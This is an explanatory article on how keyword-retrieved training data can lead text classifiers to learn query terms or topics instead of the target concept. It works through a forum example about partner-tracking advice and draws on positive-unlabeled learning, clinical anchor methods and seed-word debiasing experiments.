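# Does Keyword-Retrieved Training Data Teach a Classifier the Keywords Instead of the Concept?

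## How keyword search is used to collect training data

A text classifier is a program that sorts documents into categories, such as hate speech and everything else. Its builders usually give a learning algorithm a collection of labelled documents, the training data, and the algorithm adjusts the classifier until its answers agree with the labels. The category the builders want the classifier to recognise is the target concept. Many target concepts in content moderation and AI safety are rare, so builders often collect examples through keyword retrieval, in which they choose some telling words, the query terms, and keep the documents that contain at least one of them. This saves a great deal of labelling, but the classifier may learn the words, or the subjects in which they come up, instead of the concept.

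### Why teams do not label a random sample

Suppose the moderators of a large forum want a classifier for posts that advise someone on secretly tracking a partner. They want 1,000 examples, but only one post in a thousand gives such advice, so they would have to read about a million randomly drawn posts. Rahman, Murthy and colleagues (2021), in *An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection*, paid about $5,000 to have three crowd workers label each of 9,667 tweets, or roughly 50 cents a tweet. At that price, labeling a million posts would cost about $500,000, nearly all of it spent on posts that don't give such advice.

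Some labour is cheaper. Founta, Djouvas and colleagues (2018), in *Large Scale Crowdsourcing and Characterization of Twitter Abusive Behavior*, started from a rate of five cents for ten tweets and collected five judgments on each tweet in their main round. On those terms, labelling the same million posts would cost $25,000. Specialists cost more. Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Who Annotates in NLP?*, put the cost of having researchers code 41 scientific papers at about €6,300, or roughly €150 a paper. Those papers are long and the researchers had many questions to answer about each, but the figure gives an idea of what a team would pay for expert-vetted exemplars, which a domain expert has read in full.

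One in a thousand is a plausible assumption. *Detection of Abusive Language* (Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Kleinbauer, 2019) cites an estimate from Founta and colleagues that between 0.1% and 3% of tweets are abusive. Founta and colleagues add that the figure depends on the label. About 4% of their own random sample was abusive or hateful, which is above that range, probably because the figure combines two labels and because they had already filtered out much spam, all retweets and near-empty tweets. On Bluesky, a newer social network, *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (Majumdar, Paul and colleagues, 2026) drew 1,000 posts uniformly from the public stream and judged 2.7% of them unsafe. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* for the second quarter of 2026 puts the prevalence on Facebook of adult nudity at 0.07% to 0.08% and of violent and graphic content at 0.20% to 0.21%,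 though these figures are not exactly comparable with the others because Meta counts views, not posts.

Keyword search lowers the cost of labeling by returning a larger share of relevant posts. In 2016 Zeerak Waseem and Dirk Hovy published a dataset of nearly 17,000 tweets that they had collected by searching for hate-related terms and users. Founta and colleagues counted 12% of the tweets as labeled racist and 20% as labeled sexist. If the forum moderators found a query with a similar yield, they would need to label a little over 3,000 posts, which would cost about $1,600. Few dataset builders have given up such savings to rely on random sampling alone. None of the six abuse datasets that Wiegand and colleagues examined came from purely random sampling, and their paper traces inflated test scores to the way the posts were chosen.

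Researchers still use keyword search now that large language models are available. Tabassum, Dandekar and colleagues (2026), in *When Technically Plausible Advice Is Unsafe*, studied technology-facilitated abuse, meaning the use of phones, accounts and other everyday technology to stalk, harass or control someone. They collected 3,267 posts from a Reddit forum about stalking and sorted them by the technology involved. Some categories were rare. Image and video manipulation appeared in 1.2% of the posts, so a sample of 210, the number that one pair of coders began with, would contain two or three. The team therefore ran targeted keyword searches for sparse categories, such as gaming platforms, financial applications and image manipulation, and used the results to develop its list of categories and its classifiers. It rightly did not use those posts to estimate how common each kind of abuse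 is, because targeted searches inflate the share of the categories they target. The classifiers were language models working from written instructions and a few labelled examples, so the retrieved posts could shape a prompt but not a set of trained weights.

### Who picks the words, and how well

The training data, and any classifier trained on it, depend on the query terms, and people choose these inconsistently. King, Lam and Roberts (2017), in *Computer-Assisted Keyword and Document Set Discovery from Unstructured Text*, asked 43 people, most of them politics undergraduates at a selective college, to imagine 10,000 Twitter posts containing "healthcare" from around the time of the US Supreme Court's ruling on Obamacare. The participants, who could look at a sample of the posts, had to list keywords that would pick out the posts about Obamacare and exclude the rest. The researchers repeated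 the exercise for the 2013 Boston Marathon bombing.

The median participant suggested eight keywords for Obamacare and seven for Boston. Together, the 43 participants suggested 149 different keywords for Obamacare, and 66% of these were each suggested by only one person. For Boston, the share was 59%. No two people wrote the same list, yet nearly all the words were plainly relevant once someone had named them. The paper attributes this to a known quirk of memory in which the first few items a person recalls inhibit recall of others that the person would recognise immediately on a page.

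The lists also retrieved different documents. King and colleagues scored the sentiment of the tweets that each Boston list retrieved, counting positive words as +1 and negative words as −1. The tweets looked extremely negative for some lists and fairly positive for others, because some people had thought of the attack when writing their lists and others had thought of the city's solidarity afterwards.

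The experiment measured how much people's lists agreed, not what share of the relevant posts each list caught. Two lists with little in common can still retrieve mostly the same posts if each includes one very frequent word. The participants were also students working from memory, not moderators with months of experience, so the paper's remark that even experts do badly at this task goes beyond the data. The sentiment result is harder to dismiss because it shows that the retrieved sets differed in substance.

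People also change the words they use for a topic. King and colleagues describe how Bostonians on Twitter switched from #BostonBombings to #BostonStrong, and how Chinese users, after censors blocked the name of the artist Ai Weiwei, wrote "AWW" or a word for love that sounds like "Ai". A search for the old term misses those posts. Examples of the target concept that contain no query term are off-query positives. They matter more than usual for harmful content, because the people who write it often have a reason to avoid the obvious words.

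Some teams try to fill gaps in their keyword list by adding terms as they search. *When Youth Enter the Algorithmic Wild* (2026), a study of harmful videos that feature or target teenagers on two Chinese platforms, started from seed terms, added recurring terms from the videos it found, and stopped when two consecutive rounds produced no new keywords. This helps recover terms the researchers forgot, but it cannot establish that the list is complete, because each round draws new terms only from videos found with earlier ones.

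Some researchers select posts with a model instead of a keyword list. *Beyond One-Size-Fits-All* (2025), a study of posts on the social network Mastodon, used a Llama language model to classify 15,000 posts, 2,384 as harmful and 12,616 as benign. People then labeled 1,500 posts from each group. Rahman and colleagues scored a large random collection of tweets with classifiers from earlier hate-speech datasets, then had people label a sample of the tweets that scored above a threshold. The labelers found 14.1% of that sample hateful. A model can find posts that no word list would match, but it also misses some, and Rahman and colleagues acknowledge that biases in the older datasets can carry over.

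### From search results to labels

After retrieving documents by keyword, a team still has to decide what counts as a positive example and where to get negative examples. Three designs are common, and the forum moderators could use any of them with the query terms "GPS tracker" and "spyware".

**Query as label.** The moderators label every post that contains a query term as harmful and every other post as harmless, without reading any of them. This can mislabel a woman's question about removing spyware from her phone as harmful and a man's explanation of how to read his wife's messages through a shared account as harmless. King and colleagues used a version of this design to test an algorithm that suggests keywords. They used tweets with the hashtag #bostonbombings as examples of the topic and tweets from the days before the attack as examples of unrelated text. Before the analysis, they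 deleted the hashtag and the word "boston" from all the tweets because leaving them in would have made the task trivial.

**Query then annotate.** The moderators retrieve 5,000 posts that contain a query term, and people read them all, marking, say, 1,000 as harmful and 4,000 as harmless. The post from the woman with spyware on her phone is now correctly labeled harmless, as are many others that use the same vocabulary. But every post in the training set, harmful or harmless, still contains a query term. Thomas Davidson and colleagues built a hate-speech dataset this way, with about 25,000 tweets that all contain terms from a hate-speech lexicon. Crowd workers judged 6% of the tweets hateful and 77% offensive but not hateful.

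**Retrieved positives with random negatives.** The moderators keep the 1,000 harmful posts that people have checked, and for negatives they draw random posts from the whole forum, about topics such as football, recipes and broken printers. All the labels are correct, but every positive contains a query term and hardly any negative does. The keyword algorithm of King and colleagues uses a similar design, with a narrow query in place of the human check. It trains classifiers to distinguish the retrieved documents from a sample of the wider collection, then examines their mistakes, because a document that a classifier wrongly assigns to the retrieved set probably contains relevant words that nobody had listed.

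Some projects combine keyword search with random sampling. Founta and colleagues drew one eighth of their 80,000 tweets from posts with strongly negative sentiment and at least one offensive word, and the rest at random. *Beyond the Explicit* (2026), a dataset of short videos, combines keyword search with random browsing of the feed. It also includes matched negatives, which are harmless videos that resemble harmful ones in look or theme. Purely random negatives often lack such examples.

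Keyword retrieval distorts some collections more than others, and a team can check how much. Kunilovskaya and colleagues searched titles and abstracts for 34 keywords to find papers about human annotation, then compared the results with a random sample from the same venues and years. Across 67 frequencies, the average difference was no more than 5.2 percentage points. However, researchers writing about annotation have good reason to use the standard terms, unlike people who write abuse.

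### Counting the errors

Four numbers recur in the evidence on these classifiers, and all four can be calculated from one table. For example, a classifier might give the following results on 100,000 forum posts, of which 100 are harmful.

| | Classifier flags the post | Classifier passes the post |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful (100) | 80 true positives | 20 false negatives |
| Harmless (99,900) | 999 false positives | 98,901 true negatives |

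- Precision is the share of flagged posts that are harmful: 80 / (80 + 999), or 7.4%.
- Recall is the share of harmful posts that the classifier flags: 80 / 100, or 80%.
- The false-positive rate is the share of harmless posts that it flags: 999 / 99,900, or 1%.
- F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), here 0.14. It is low whenever either of the two is low.

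If the same classifier is tested on 100 harmful and 100 harmless posts, with the same recall and false-positive rate, it flags 80 of the harmful posts and one of the harmless ones. Its precision rises to 99% and its F1 to 0.88. Precision equals π × recall / (π × recall + (1 − π) × false-positive rate), where π is the share of harmful posts. Using a query to increase that share in a test set therefore inflates precision and F1, even when recall and the false-positive rate don't change.

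In practice, a classifier's error rates seldom stay the same from one sample to another. The best model that Majumdar and colleagues tested on random Bluesky posts had a precision of 0.55 and a recall of 0.67 on those posts, compared with 0.88 and 0.97 on posts that the platform had already moderated. A change in π, the share of positive posts, cannot raise recall by itself, so the positive posts in the moderated sample were easier to detect as well as more common.

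A query is a crude classifier, so precision and recall apply to it too. The moderators can learn its precision from the labels they pay for, but not its recall, because the labeled data doesn't include the positives that the query missed.

### What the classifier may have learned

A good score does not show how a classifier makes its decisions. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on standard benchmarks but fails when conditions change. One example is a network that recognises cows on grass but not at the beach, because it relied on the grass. A shortcut feature is one that predicts the label in the training data but does not define the target concept.

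In a toy experiment, Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network could solve the task by using shape, the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller), or position. It used position, so it did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement but no better than guessing when the shapes were moved. A test set from the same source as the training set cannot show which rule a network has learned, because all three rules give correct answers on it. Geirhos and colleagues add that more data of the same kind does not reliably remove opportunities to learn an unintended rule.

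Keyword retrieval can create the same ambiguity in text. A classifier trained on the forum posts might respond to the query terms, to the topic around them (surveillance between partners), or to the concept (advice on secret tracking). Each leads to different mistakes on the same posts.

| Post | Learned the query terms | Learned the topic | Learned the concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| A delivery firm asks which GPS tracker suits its vans (harmless) | false alarm | passes | passes |
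| A woman asks how to find the GPS tracker her ex hid in her car (harmless) | false alarm | false alarm | passes |
| A woman asks whether her husband can see her location through a shared account (harmless) | passes | false alarm | passes |
| A man explains how to follow his wife's location through a shared account (harmful) | misses | flags | flags |
| A regular gives tracking advice in slang that outsiders would not recognise (harmful) | misses | misses | flags |

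Each column describes a simplified case. A real classifier scores each post and can combine all three, in proportions that depend on the negatives in its training data. If the moderators test it only on more posts from their own search, the test will include no posts like those in the last three rows, and a classifier that misses every harmful post without a query term can still reach 100% recall.

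## What a classifier can learn from a sample chosen by a query

Suppose the forum has 1,000,000 posts, of which 1,000 advise someone on secretly tracking a partner. The moderators' query, "GPS tracker" or "spyware", matches 600 of these harmful posts and 2,000 of the 999,000 harmless ones. Its recall is therefore 60%, and its precision is 600 / 2,600, or 23%. The 400 harmful posts it misses are off-query positives. These counts determine what a classifier gains by learning the query terms under each of the three designs.

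### Three training sets from one query

Under query as label, the 2,600 matching posts are the positives and the other 997,400 are the negatives. The rule "contains a query term" agrees with every label, so a classifier that departs from it on even one post fits the labels less well. A classifier that recognised the target concept perfectly would disagree with the labels on 2,400 posts, namely the 400 harmful posts that the query missed and the 2,000 harmless posts that it caught. Scored against these labels, it would have a precision of 60% and a recall of 23%. A real model may not fully reproduce the query, for example because its training ends early, but it can recognise the concept better than the query does only by disagreeing with some of its labels.

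To build a dataset from retrieved positives and random negatives, the moderators read the 2,600 posts that match the query, keep the 600 harmful ones, and add 10,000 random posts that they know to be harmless. About 20 of these random posts contain a query term. On held-out posts from the same two sources, the rule "contains a query term" catches every positive and wrongly flags 0.2% of the negatives. On the whole forum, the same rule has a recall of 60% and a precision of 23%. Having experts read every positive in full would not change these figures, because it would confirm that the 600 posts are harmful but would not find the 400 harmful posts that the query missed.

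A classifier that had learned the concept would label all 10,600 training posts correctly, 20 more than the query rule. That advantage only weakly favors learning the concept, and 20 posts are very few from which to learn how a woman searching her car for a tracker differs from a man hiding one. Adding matched negatives would increase the advantage but would not help with off-query positives. Every positive in the training set contains a query term, so the best possible classifier for this set treats the lack of one as proof that a post is harmless.

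Under query then annotate, the training set is the 2,600 matching posts, of which 600 are labelled harmful and 2,000 harmless. Every post contains a query term, so the classifier cannot tell harmful posts from harmless ones by checking whether one is present. It may still rely on a single term. Suppose "GPS tracker" appeared in 1,000 of the posts, 500 of them harmful, and "spyware" in the other 1,600, 100 of them harmful. A classifier that flagged every mention of a GPS tracker would then reach 83% recall and 50% precision on held-out posts without learning the concept.

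This design also doesn't determine how the classifier behaves on the rest of the forum. A logistic regression, for example, adds up a constant, a weight for "contains a query term" and weights for the other words, then turns the sum into a probability. The query feature equals 1 in every training post, so the data determine only the total of the constant and the query weight. Two models that split this total differently agree on all 2,600 posts that match the query but can disagree on all 997,400 others. Harmful posts are also much rarer outside the query, at 0.04% compared with 23% inside it. A 1% false-positive rate on off-query posts would produce 9,970 false alarms, compared with at most 400 correct detections. The moderators could avoid this by running the classifier only on posts that match the query, but that would cap their recall at 60%.

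The table gives the scores of the rule "contains a query term" on held-out data from each design and on the whole forum.

| Where the moderators test the rule | Recall | False-positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query as label | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Retrieved positives with random negatives (600 and 10,000) | 100% | 0.2% | 97% |
| Query then annotate | 100% | 100% | 23% |
| Whole forum, true labels | 60% | 0.2% | 23% |

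### Why reweighting cannot bring back the missing posts

Statisticians often correct a skewed sample by giving extra weight to the cases it under-represents. If a survey reaches half as many young people as it should, each young respondent counts twice. This does not work for a keyword sample, for reasons shown in research on learning from positive and unlabelled data, where some positives are labelled and the status of everything else is unknown.

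Elkan and Noto (2008), in *Learning Classifiers from Only Positive and Unlabeled Data*, had a practical case in mind, a database of proteins involved in signalling across cell membranes. Every protein in it is a positive. A protein outside it may be a negative, or it may be one that the curators have not yet found. In their notation, y = 1 means that an example is truly positive, s = 1 that it carries a label, and x is the example itself, here the text of a post. They assume that every positive has the same chance c of receiving a label, whatever its content, and call such positives "selected completely at random". It follows that

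P(s = 1 | x) = c × P(y = 1 | x).

A model trained only to tell labelled from unlabelled examples therefore ranks examples correctly by their probability of being positive, and dividing its output by c gives that probability. Elkan and Noto tried this on 500 positive and 1,000 negative artificial points, with labels on 20% of the positives. They estimated c as 0.193 from 20 labelled points. Where the data were dense, the resulting boundary closely matched that of a model trained on every true label.

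A keyword search selects posts by the words they contain rather than at random. In their survey *Learning From Positive and Unlabeled Data*, Bekker and Davis (2018) define the propensity score e(x) as the probability that a positive with content x is labelled. The distribution of labelled positives is the distribution of all positives multiplied by e(x)/c, where c is the average of e(x) over all positives. On the forum, e(x) is 1 for a harmful post that contains a query term and 0 for one that does not, and c is 0.6. The labelled sample therefore over-represents harmful posts that match the query by a factor of 1/0.6, or 1.67, and contains no harmful posts that don't match.

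*Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption* (Bekker, Robberechts and Davis, 2018) proposes a correction for uneven selection. It uses the propensity score e(x), the probability that a positive example with features x is labelled. Each labelled positive gets a weight of 1/e(x), and a copy of it joins the negatives with a weight of 1 − 1/e(x). If the moderators had labelled a quarter of the harmful posts of some kind, each labelled post would count as four positives, and its copy, with a weight of −3, would cancel the three similar posts left among the negatives. If the propensity scores are accurate, the weighted training error equals, on average, the error that the true labels would give.

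For the forum query, every labelled post has a weight of 1/1, so the correction leaves the training set unchanged. The 400 missing posts would need a weight of 1/0, and there is no labelled post to apply it to. Assigning them a small positive propensity doesn't help either. In Bekker and colleagues' formula for the error caused by wrong propensity scores, each positive contributes in proportion to 1 − e(x)/ê(x), where ê(x) is the estimate. When e(x) is 0, this factor is 1 for any estimate, so the calculation still counts the post as a full negative.

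Bekker and colleagues also consider the case in which the propensity scores are unknown. If any example could have any score, nobody could tell from the data whether an example lacks a label because it was unlikely to be selected or because it was unlikely to be positive. They therefore assume that selection depends on only some of the features, so that a researcher can split the data into groups with a constant propensity and learn within each. The moderators know exactly which features matter, because they chose the query terms. But splitting on those features produces one group in which every positive has a label and another in which none does, so nothing can be learned about the second group.

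The moderators lack labels for posts that the query did not retrieve. Only about one in 2,500 of these posts is harmful, so finding 100 harmful ones by labelling posts at random would take roughly 250,000 labels. At the 50 cents a post that Rahman and colleagues paid, this would cost about $125,000.

### When the rest of the post is enough

The selection probability is zero only for a model that can see the query terms. Suppose the moderators delete those terms from every post, leaving the text x′. A post about following a wife's car may then read much the same whether or not its author wrote "GPS tracker". If so, the query retrieved some posts with that wording, and a model can learn from them to recognise the ones the query missed.

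The assumption needed is that, within each class, matching the query is independent of x′. Among harmful posts, a share a = 0.6 match, whatever else they contain, and among harmless posts the share is b = 0.002. Writing p for P(harmful | x′), the chance of a match is then

P(match | x′) = a × p + b × (1 − p) = b + (a − b) × p.

Since a is larger than b, this chance rises linearly with p, from 0.002 when a post is certainly harmless to 0.6 when it is certainly harmful. A model trained to predict from x′ whether the deleted terms were present therefore ranks posts, including off-query positives, by how likely they are to be harmful. If the remaining text always showed whether a post was harmful, all 1,000 harmful posts would score 0.6 and all the others 0.002, and any threshold in between would separate them.

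The moderators can train this model without reading any posts. It uses the same labels as the query-as-label design, in which the best possible classifier was the query itself, and the only change is that the query terms are deleted. However, the moderators can't treat its scores as probabilities of harm. A score of 0.301 corresponds to a 50% probability that a post is harmful, and the usual cut-off of 0.5 corresponds to 83%, so they would miss many harmful posts if they kept that cut-off.

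Independence also makes the other designs work. If the moderators check the retrieved posts and count only the harmful ones as positives, no harmless post gets a positive label, so b in the formula is 0, which gives Elkan and Noto's result with c = 0.6. Under query then annotate, what the classifier learns about x′ inside the query also holds outside it, but the odds need adjusting. The odds that a post is harmful are 600 to 2,000 if it matches the query and 400 to 997,000 if it doesn't, which is about 750 times lower. If a matching post with a given x′ is 90% likely to be harmful, an off-query post with the same x′ is only 1.2% likely to be.

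Avrim Blum and Tom Mitchell relied on a similar assumption when they introduced co-training in 1998. In co-training, two classifiers see different views of the same example, such as the words on a web page and the words in links that point to it, and each labels examples for the other to learn from. Blum and Mitchell assumed that either view is enough to recognise the class and that the two views are independent once the class is known. On the forum, one view would be the query terms and the other the rest of the post.

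### Anchors in hospital records

The fullest measurements of this approach come from medicine. Halpern (2016), in *Semi-Supervised Learning for Electronic Phenotyping in Support of Precision Medicine*, describes a method that trains classifiers on "anchors" and compares it to a single step of co-training. An anchor is a feature that an expert chooses because its presence should make it nearly certain that the patient has the condition. Among patients with the condition, its presence should also not depend on anything else in the record. For example, the phrase "from nursing home" is an anchor for living in one, though it may miss many residents because nurses can word the same fact differently.

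In *Electronic medical record phenotyping using the anchor and learn framework*, Halpern, Horng and colleagues (2016) applied the method to emergency department visits at a Boston hospital. One emergency physician chose anchors for 42 conditions, spending about ten minutes on each. The anchors included phrases, diagnosis codes and drugs. The researchers removed the anchors from 200,000 records, along with the three words on either side of each text anchor, and trained a logistic regression to predict which records had contained an anchor. In use, a record with an anchor gets a score of 1, and any other record gets the model's score, rescaled as Elkan and Noto propose.

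For eight of the conditions, the researchers had doctors' answers, given at the end of a visit, to questions such as "Do you think this patient has pneumonia?" The table compares the anchors with the classifiers trained from them. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with the condition scores higher than a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking. The anchors' precision and recall come from Halpern's thesis. Halpern notes there that the doctors' answers missed some true cases, so the precision figures are somewhat too low.

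| Condition | Anchor precision | Anchor recall | AUC on arrival | AUC at end of visit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 0.86 | 0.67 | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| Septic shock | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.97 |
| Infection | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| Suspected heart problem | 0.55 | 0.36 | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| Cancer | 0.41 | 0.78 | 0.88 | 0.95 |
| Taking anticoagulants | 0.54 | 0.73 | 0.83 | 0.94 |
| Nursing home resident | 0.68 | 0.22 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
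| Weakened immune system | 0.22 | 0.77 | 0.85 | 0.90 |

The classifiers found patients whom the anchors had missed. For suspected heart problems at the end of the visit, searching for the anchors visible to doctors by then had a precision of 0.58 and a recall of 0.34. The classifier raised recall to 0.67, at a precision of 0.5. An hour after arrival, the cancer classifier raised recall from 0.5 to 0.7 at the same precision, but the anticoagulant classifier added little. The models had learned wording that the physician never listed, such as "DM2" and "DMII" for diabetes, and treatments such as prednisone for allergic reactions.

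Halpern and colleagues report that the anchor method did better than ordinary training on 5,000 hand-labelled patients for every condition except nursing home residence. However, they had too few labels to train the ordinary classifier for cancer and anticoagulants, so the claim is based on six comparisons, and the anchor method did better in five. The anchor method also had 40 times as many records to learn from. That is a fair advantage, since the method is meant to avoid hand labelling, but it means the comparison does not show that an anchor is as good as a doctor's label when the number of records is the same.

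The anchors for a weakened immune system are the most similar to the forum query, with a precision of 22% and a recall of 77%. Despite an AUC of 0.90, the classifier could reach a precision of 0.5 an hour after arrival only with a recall of 0.04, and Halpern concludes that it would probably not go into use without improvement. He suggests that the physician who chose the anchors meant to include anyone at risk of a weakened immune system, while the doctors who supplied the answers may have counted only patients who had one at the time. If so, the classifier learned a concept close to the one it was tested on, and the anchors fitted the learned concept better. The forum would also be harder because only 0.1% of its posts were positive, compared with 2% to 21% of the labelled patients for each condition, and the same AUC gives a much lower precision when positives are so rare.

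Halpern acknowledges that the independence condition is unlikely to hold perfectly in real data and has no clear test. He recommends indirect checks, including two that the forum moderators could do in an afternoon. One is to look at the features with the largest weights and ask whether they have some other reason to occur with the anchor. For example, a drug's name in the doctor's notes has such a reason when the anchor is the record of dispensing that drug. Another is to read high-scoring records that contain no anchor and see whether those patients have the intended condition or only a related one.

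Hospital records suit the method because different people and machines produce them. A dispensing cabinet logs the drug, a laboratory reports the blood test and a nurse types the note, so an anchor in one part need not be tied to the wording of another. *Anchored Discrete Factor Analysis* (2015) applied the idea to Stack Overflow, a site for programming questions, using a tag's name in a question's header as the anchor for that tag. But the same person usually writes both the header and the body, just as one person usually writes both the query terms and the rest of a forum post, and an author who avoids one telling word may well avoid others.

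### When posts differ in more than the query terms

If independence fails, a and b are no longer constants. Each depends on the rest of the text, and the formula becomes

P(match | x′) = b(x′) + (a(x′) − b(x′)) × p.

The model's score then reflects both how likely a post is to be harmful and how often posts worded that way contain the query terms.

Harmless posts on the query's topic cause one kind of error. Suppose 5,000 harmless posts on the forum discuss surveillance between partners, and 1,500 of them contain a query term. That is a match rate of 30%, while the derivation assumed 0.2%. A model trained to predict the match gives such a post a score of about 0.3, which moderators who trusted the original formula would read as a 50% chance that it is harmful. The model has learned the topic, so it flags the post from the woman looking for her ex's tracker even after the query terms are removed.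 Checking the retrieved posts removes this error in principle, because harmless posts on the topic are then never labeled positive. But only about 50 of 10,000 random negatives would be on the topic, so the classifier would still see few examples of harmless posts about it.

Errors on harmful posts are harder to correct, and their size depends on how much the harmful posts that the query missed differ from the ones it found. Sometimes only the keyword differs. Chinese users who wrote "AWW" for Ai Weiwei could leave the rest of a post unchanged, and a model trained on x′ could still recognise the post.

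Suppose instead that 300 of the 1,000 harmful posts are in a slang that shares no wording with the other 700. The query matches 600 of those 700, or 86%, and none of the 300. Its overall recall is still 60%, so even moderators who knew that figure could not tell from it that the query misses all the slang posts. For a slang post, a(x′) is 0. The post is certainly harmful, so p is 1 and the formula gives it a score of 0, below the 0.002 of a post about football. The 300 slang posts therefore rank at the bottom, and the moderators could catch them only by flagging the entire forum.

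Implied abuse can be less damaging, because a hint that contains no query terms is often ambiguous too. "I always know when she leaves the gym" might come from a stalker or from a husband who drives his wife home. Bekker and Davis describe a condition that covers such cases: the more a positive resembles the negatives, the less likely it is to be labeled. If the moderators count only checked posts as positives, a post's score is its chance of being harmful multiplied by the chance that a harmful post with that wording matches the query. When both chances rise together, ranking posts by score gives the same order as ranking them by their chance of being harmful. A blunt post with a 90% chance of being harmful and a 70% chance of matching would score 0.63, and a veiled one with chances of 40% and 10% would score 0.04. The veiled post falls far below any threshold the moderators would choose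 by looking at retrieved positives, but anyone working down the ranking would still reach it before the posts about recipes and printers. The slang posts don't meet this condition, because they never match the query even though they are unmistakable to an insider.

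## Experiments in which keywords assign the labels

Researchers can test how far a classifier relies on its query terms by taking a dataset whose true labels they know, setting those labels aside, and using keywords to assign new ones. Dong, Wang and Shang (2023) did this in *Debiasing Made State-of-the-art* with six collections of news articles, newsgroup messages and film reviews. Each class has a list of seed words. A document gets the label of the class whose seed words it contains most often, and a document with no seed words stays unlabelled.

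This is query as label with several classes, but the negatives differ from those in the forum example. Each class has its own seed words, so the classifier learns to tell documents that match one list from documents that match another. The forum classifier instead has to tell matching posts from a background in which hardly any posts match.

Across the six collections, between 11% and 32% of the labels assigned by seed matching were wrong. One newsgroup message complains about pointless options on cars and mentions power windows, so seed matching labels it Computer, although the dataset files cars under Sports. Another reports a circuit judge's order about protests outside an abortion clinic, and seed matching labels it Science because of the word "circuit".

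### The same errors, placed at random

A common way to handle wrong labels is to train a classifier on all the labels, keep the ones it is most confident about, and train again on those. This works only if the classifier is less confident about the wrong labels than about the right ones. With seed-word labels it often isn't, and Dong and colleagues wanted to know whether the number of errors or their pattern caused this.

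One experiment compared seed-word labels with a control made by randomly flipping some of the true labels on the same documents. The control matched the seed-word labels' error rate overall, within each class and between each pair of classes. A classifier's confidence scores reliably identified the correct labels when it was trained on the control, but not when it was trained on the seed-word labels, which contained exactly as many errors.

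Selecting labels by confidence can keep wrong labels that follow a keyword, even when it would remove the same number of random errors. Suppose 2,000 of the labelled messages are about cars, and 100 of these mention windows. Seed matching labels those 100 Computer and the other 1,900 Sports. A classifier that has learned the word "windows" can predict all 100 wrong labels with near certainty, so they survive the selection. Now suppose that 100 car messages picked at random are labelled Computer instead. Nothing in their text sets them apart from the other 1,900, so unless the classifier memorises individual messages, the best it can do is give every car message a 5% chance of being labelled Computer. The 100 wrong labels then get 5% confidence, and the selection drops them.

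Deleting "windows" from the text turns the first case into the second if the independence condition from the forum example holds, meaning that the rest of a car message reads much the same whether or not it mentions windows.

### What deleting the seed words gained

Dong and colleagues trained BERT, a language model from 2018, on documents from which they had deleted the seed words of the assigned class. They kept the half of the labels that BERT was most confident in, trained a classifier on that half, and used it to label more documents over five rounds. The table compares this method with four alternatives: using all the seed-word labels, choosing half with the seed words left in, choosing half after deleting words at random, and using the true labels to remove every error. The scores are macro-F1, the average of each class's F1, as percentages over five runs.

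| Dataset (classes) | Wrong labels | All labels | Half, seed words left in | Half, seed words deleted | Half, random deletion | Correct labels only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News (4) | 16% | 83.9 | 82.0 | 84.2 | 86.1 | 86.2 |
| 20 Newsgroups (5) | 13% | 80.1 | 80.0 | 86.1 | 84.8 | 90.6 |
| New York Times (5) | 11% | 78.4 | 79.1 | 85.0 | 83.3 | 93.9 |
| 20 Newsgroups (17) | 26% | 69.0 | 66.6 | 75.0 | 76.8 | 81.1 |
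| New York Times (26) | 32% | 68.7 | 58.6 | 79.4 | 79.6 | 92.0 |
| Rotten Tomatoes (2) | 28% | 71.3 | 72.0 | 70.3 | 73.4 | 79.6 |

With the seed words left in, choosing labels by confidence was no better than using all the labels on four of the six datasets, and it lowered the score by ten points on the 26-class New York Times task. Deleting the seed words before choosing raised the score by 2.2 points on AG News, about 6 on the two datasets with five classes, 8.4 on the finer 20 Newsgroups task and 20.8 on the 26-class New York Times task. Compared with using all the labels, the gain on AG News was only 0.3 points, which is within the variation between runs. On the four 20 Newsgroups and New York Times tasks it was 6 to 11 points, roughly half the gain that removing every wrong label would have brought.

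Deleting the seed words lowered the score on Rotten Tomatoes by a point or two, again within the variation between runs. Seed words matched only 990 of the dataset's 10,662 film reviews, which are short, with a median of 26 words. It is the only sentiment task of the six. A long message in a topic task repeats the clue given by a word like "windows" in other words, but a seed word such as "happy" may be most of the evidence in a one-sentence review, so deleting it probably removes some of the concept along with the shortcut.

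LOPS, an earlier method, tries to filter out wrong labels without deleting the seed words, by keeping the labels that the classifier learns first. It scored 88.4 and 81.6 on the two New York Times tasks, above both kinds of deletion, but scored below them on AG News and both 20 Newsgroups tasks. So the order in which a classifier learns labels can help identify the wrong ones even when the seed words remain in the text, though its final confidence is a poor indicator.

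These results apply only partly to the forum. The errors that deletion exposes are documents on another subject, such as the car message among the computer messages. The forum's equivalent is the delivery firm's question about its vans. The post from the woman whose ex hid a tracker in her car is different, because it stays on the query's topic after the deletion. None of the six tasks has classes that share a subject but differ in what the writer is trying to do. The paper also reports F1 scores only for whole datasets, so readers can't tell how much of the gain came from documents with no seed word, which correspond to off-query positives.

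### Deleting words at random

A team that inherits a dataset may not know which words its builders searched for. Dong and colleagues propose deleting most of the words in every document at random, on the grounds that a document usually contains only one or two seed words and many other words that indicate its class. If each word has a chance p of deletion, and the document contains n_s seed words and n_c class-indicative words, then the chance that it loses every seed word and keeps at least one indicative word is

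r = p^(n_s) × (1 − p^(n_c)).

The first factor rises with p and the second falls. Setting the derivative to zero gives p^(n_c) = n_s / (n_s + n_c), so the best deletion rate is

p = (n_s / (n_s + n_c))^(1/n_c).

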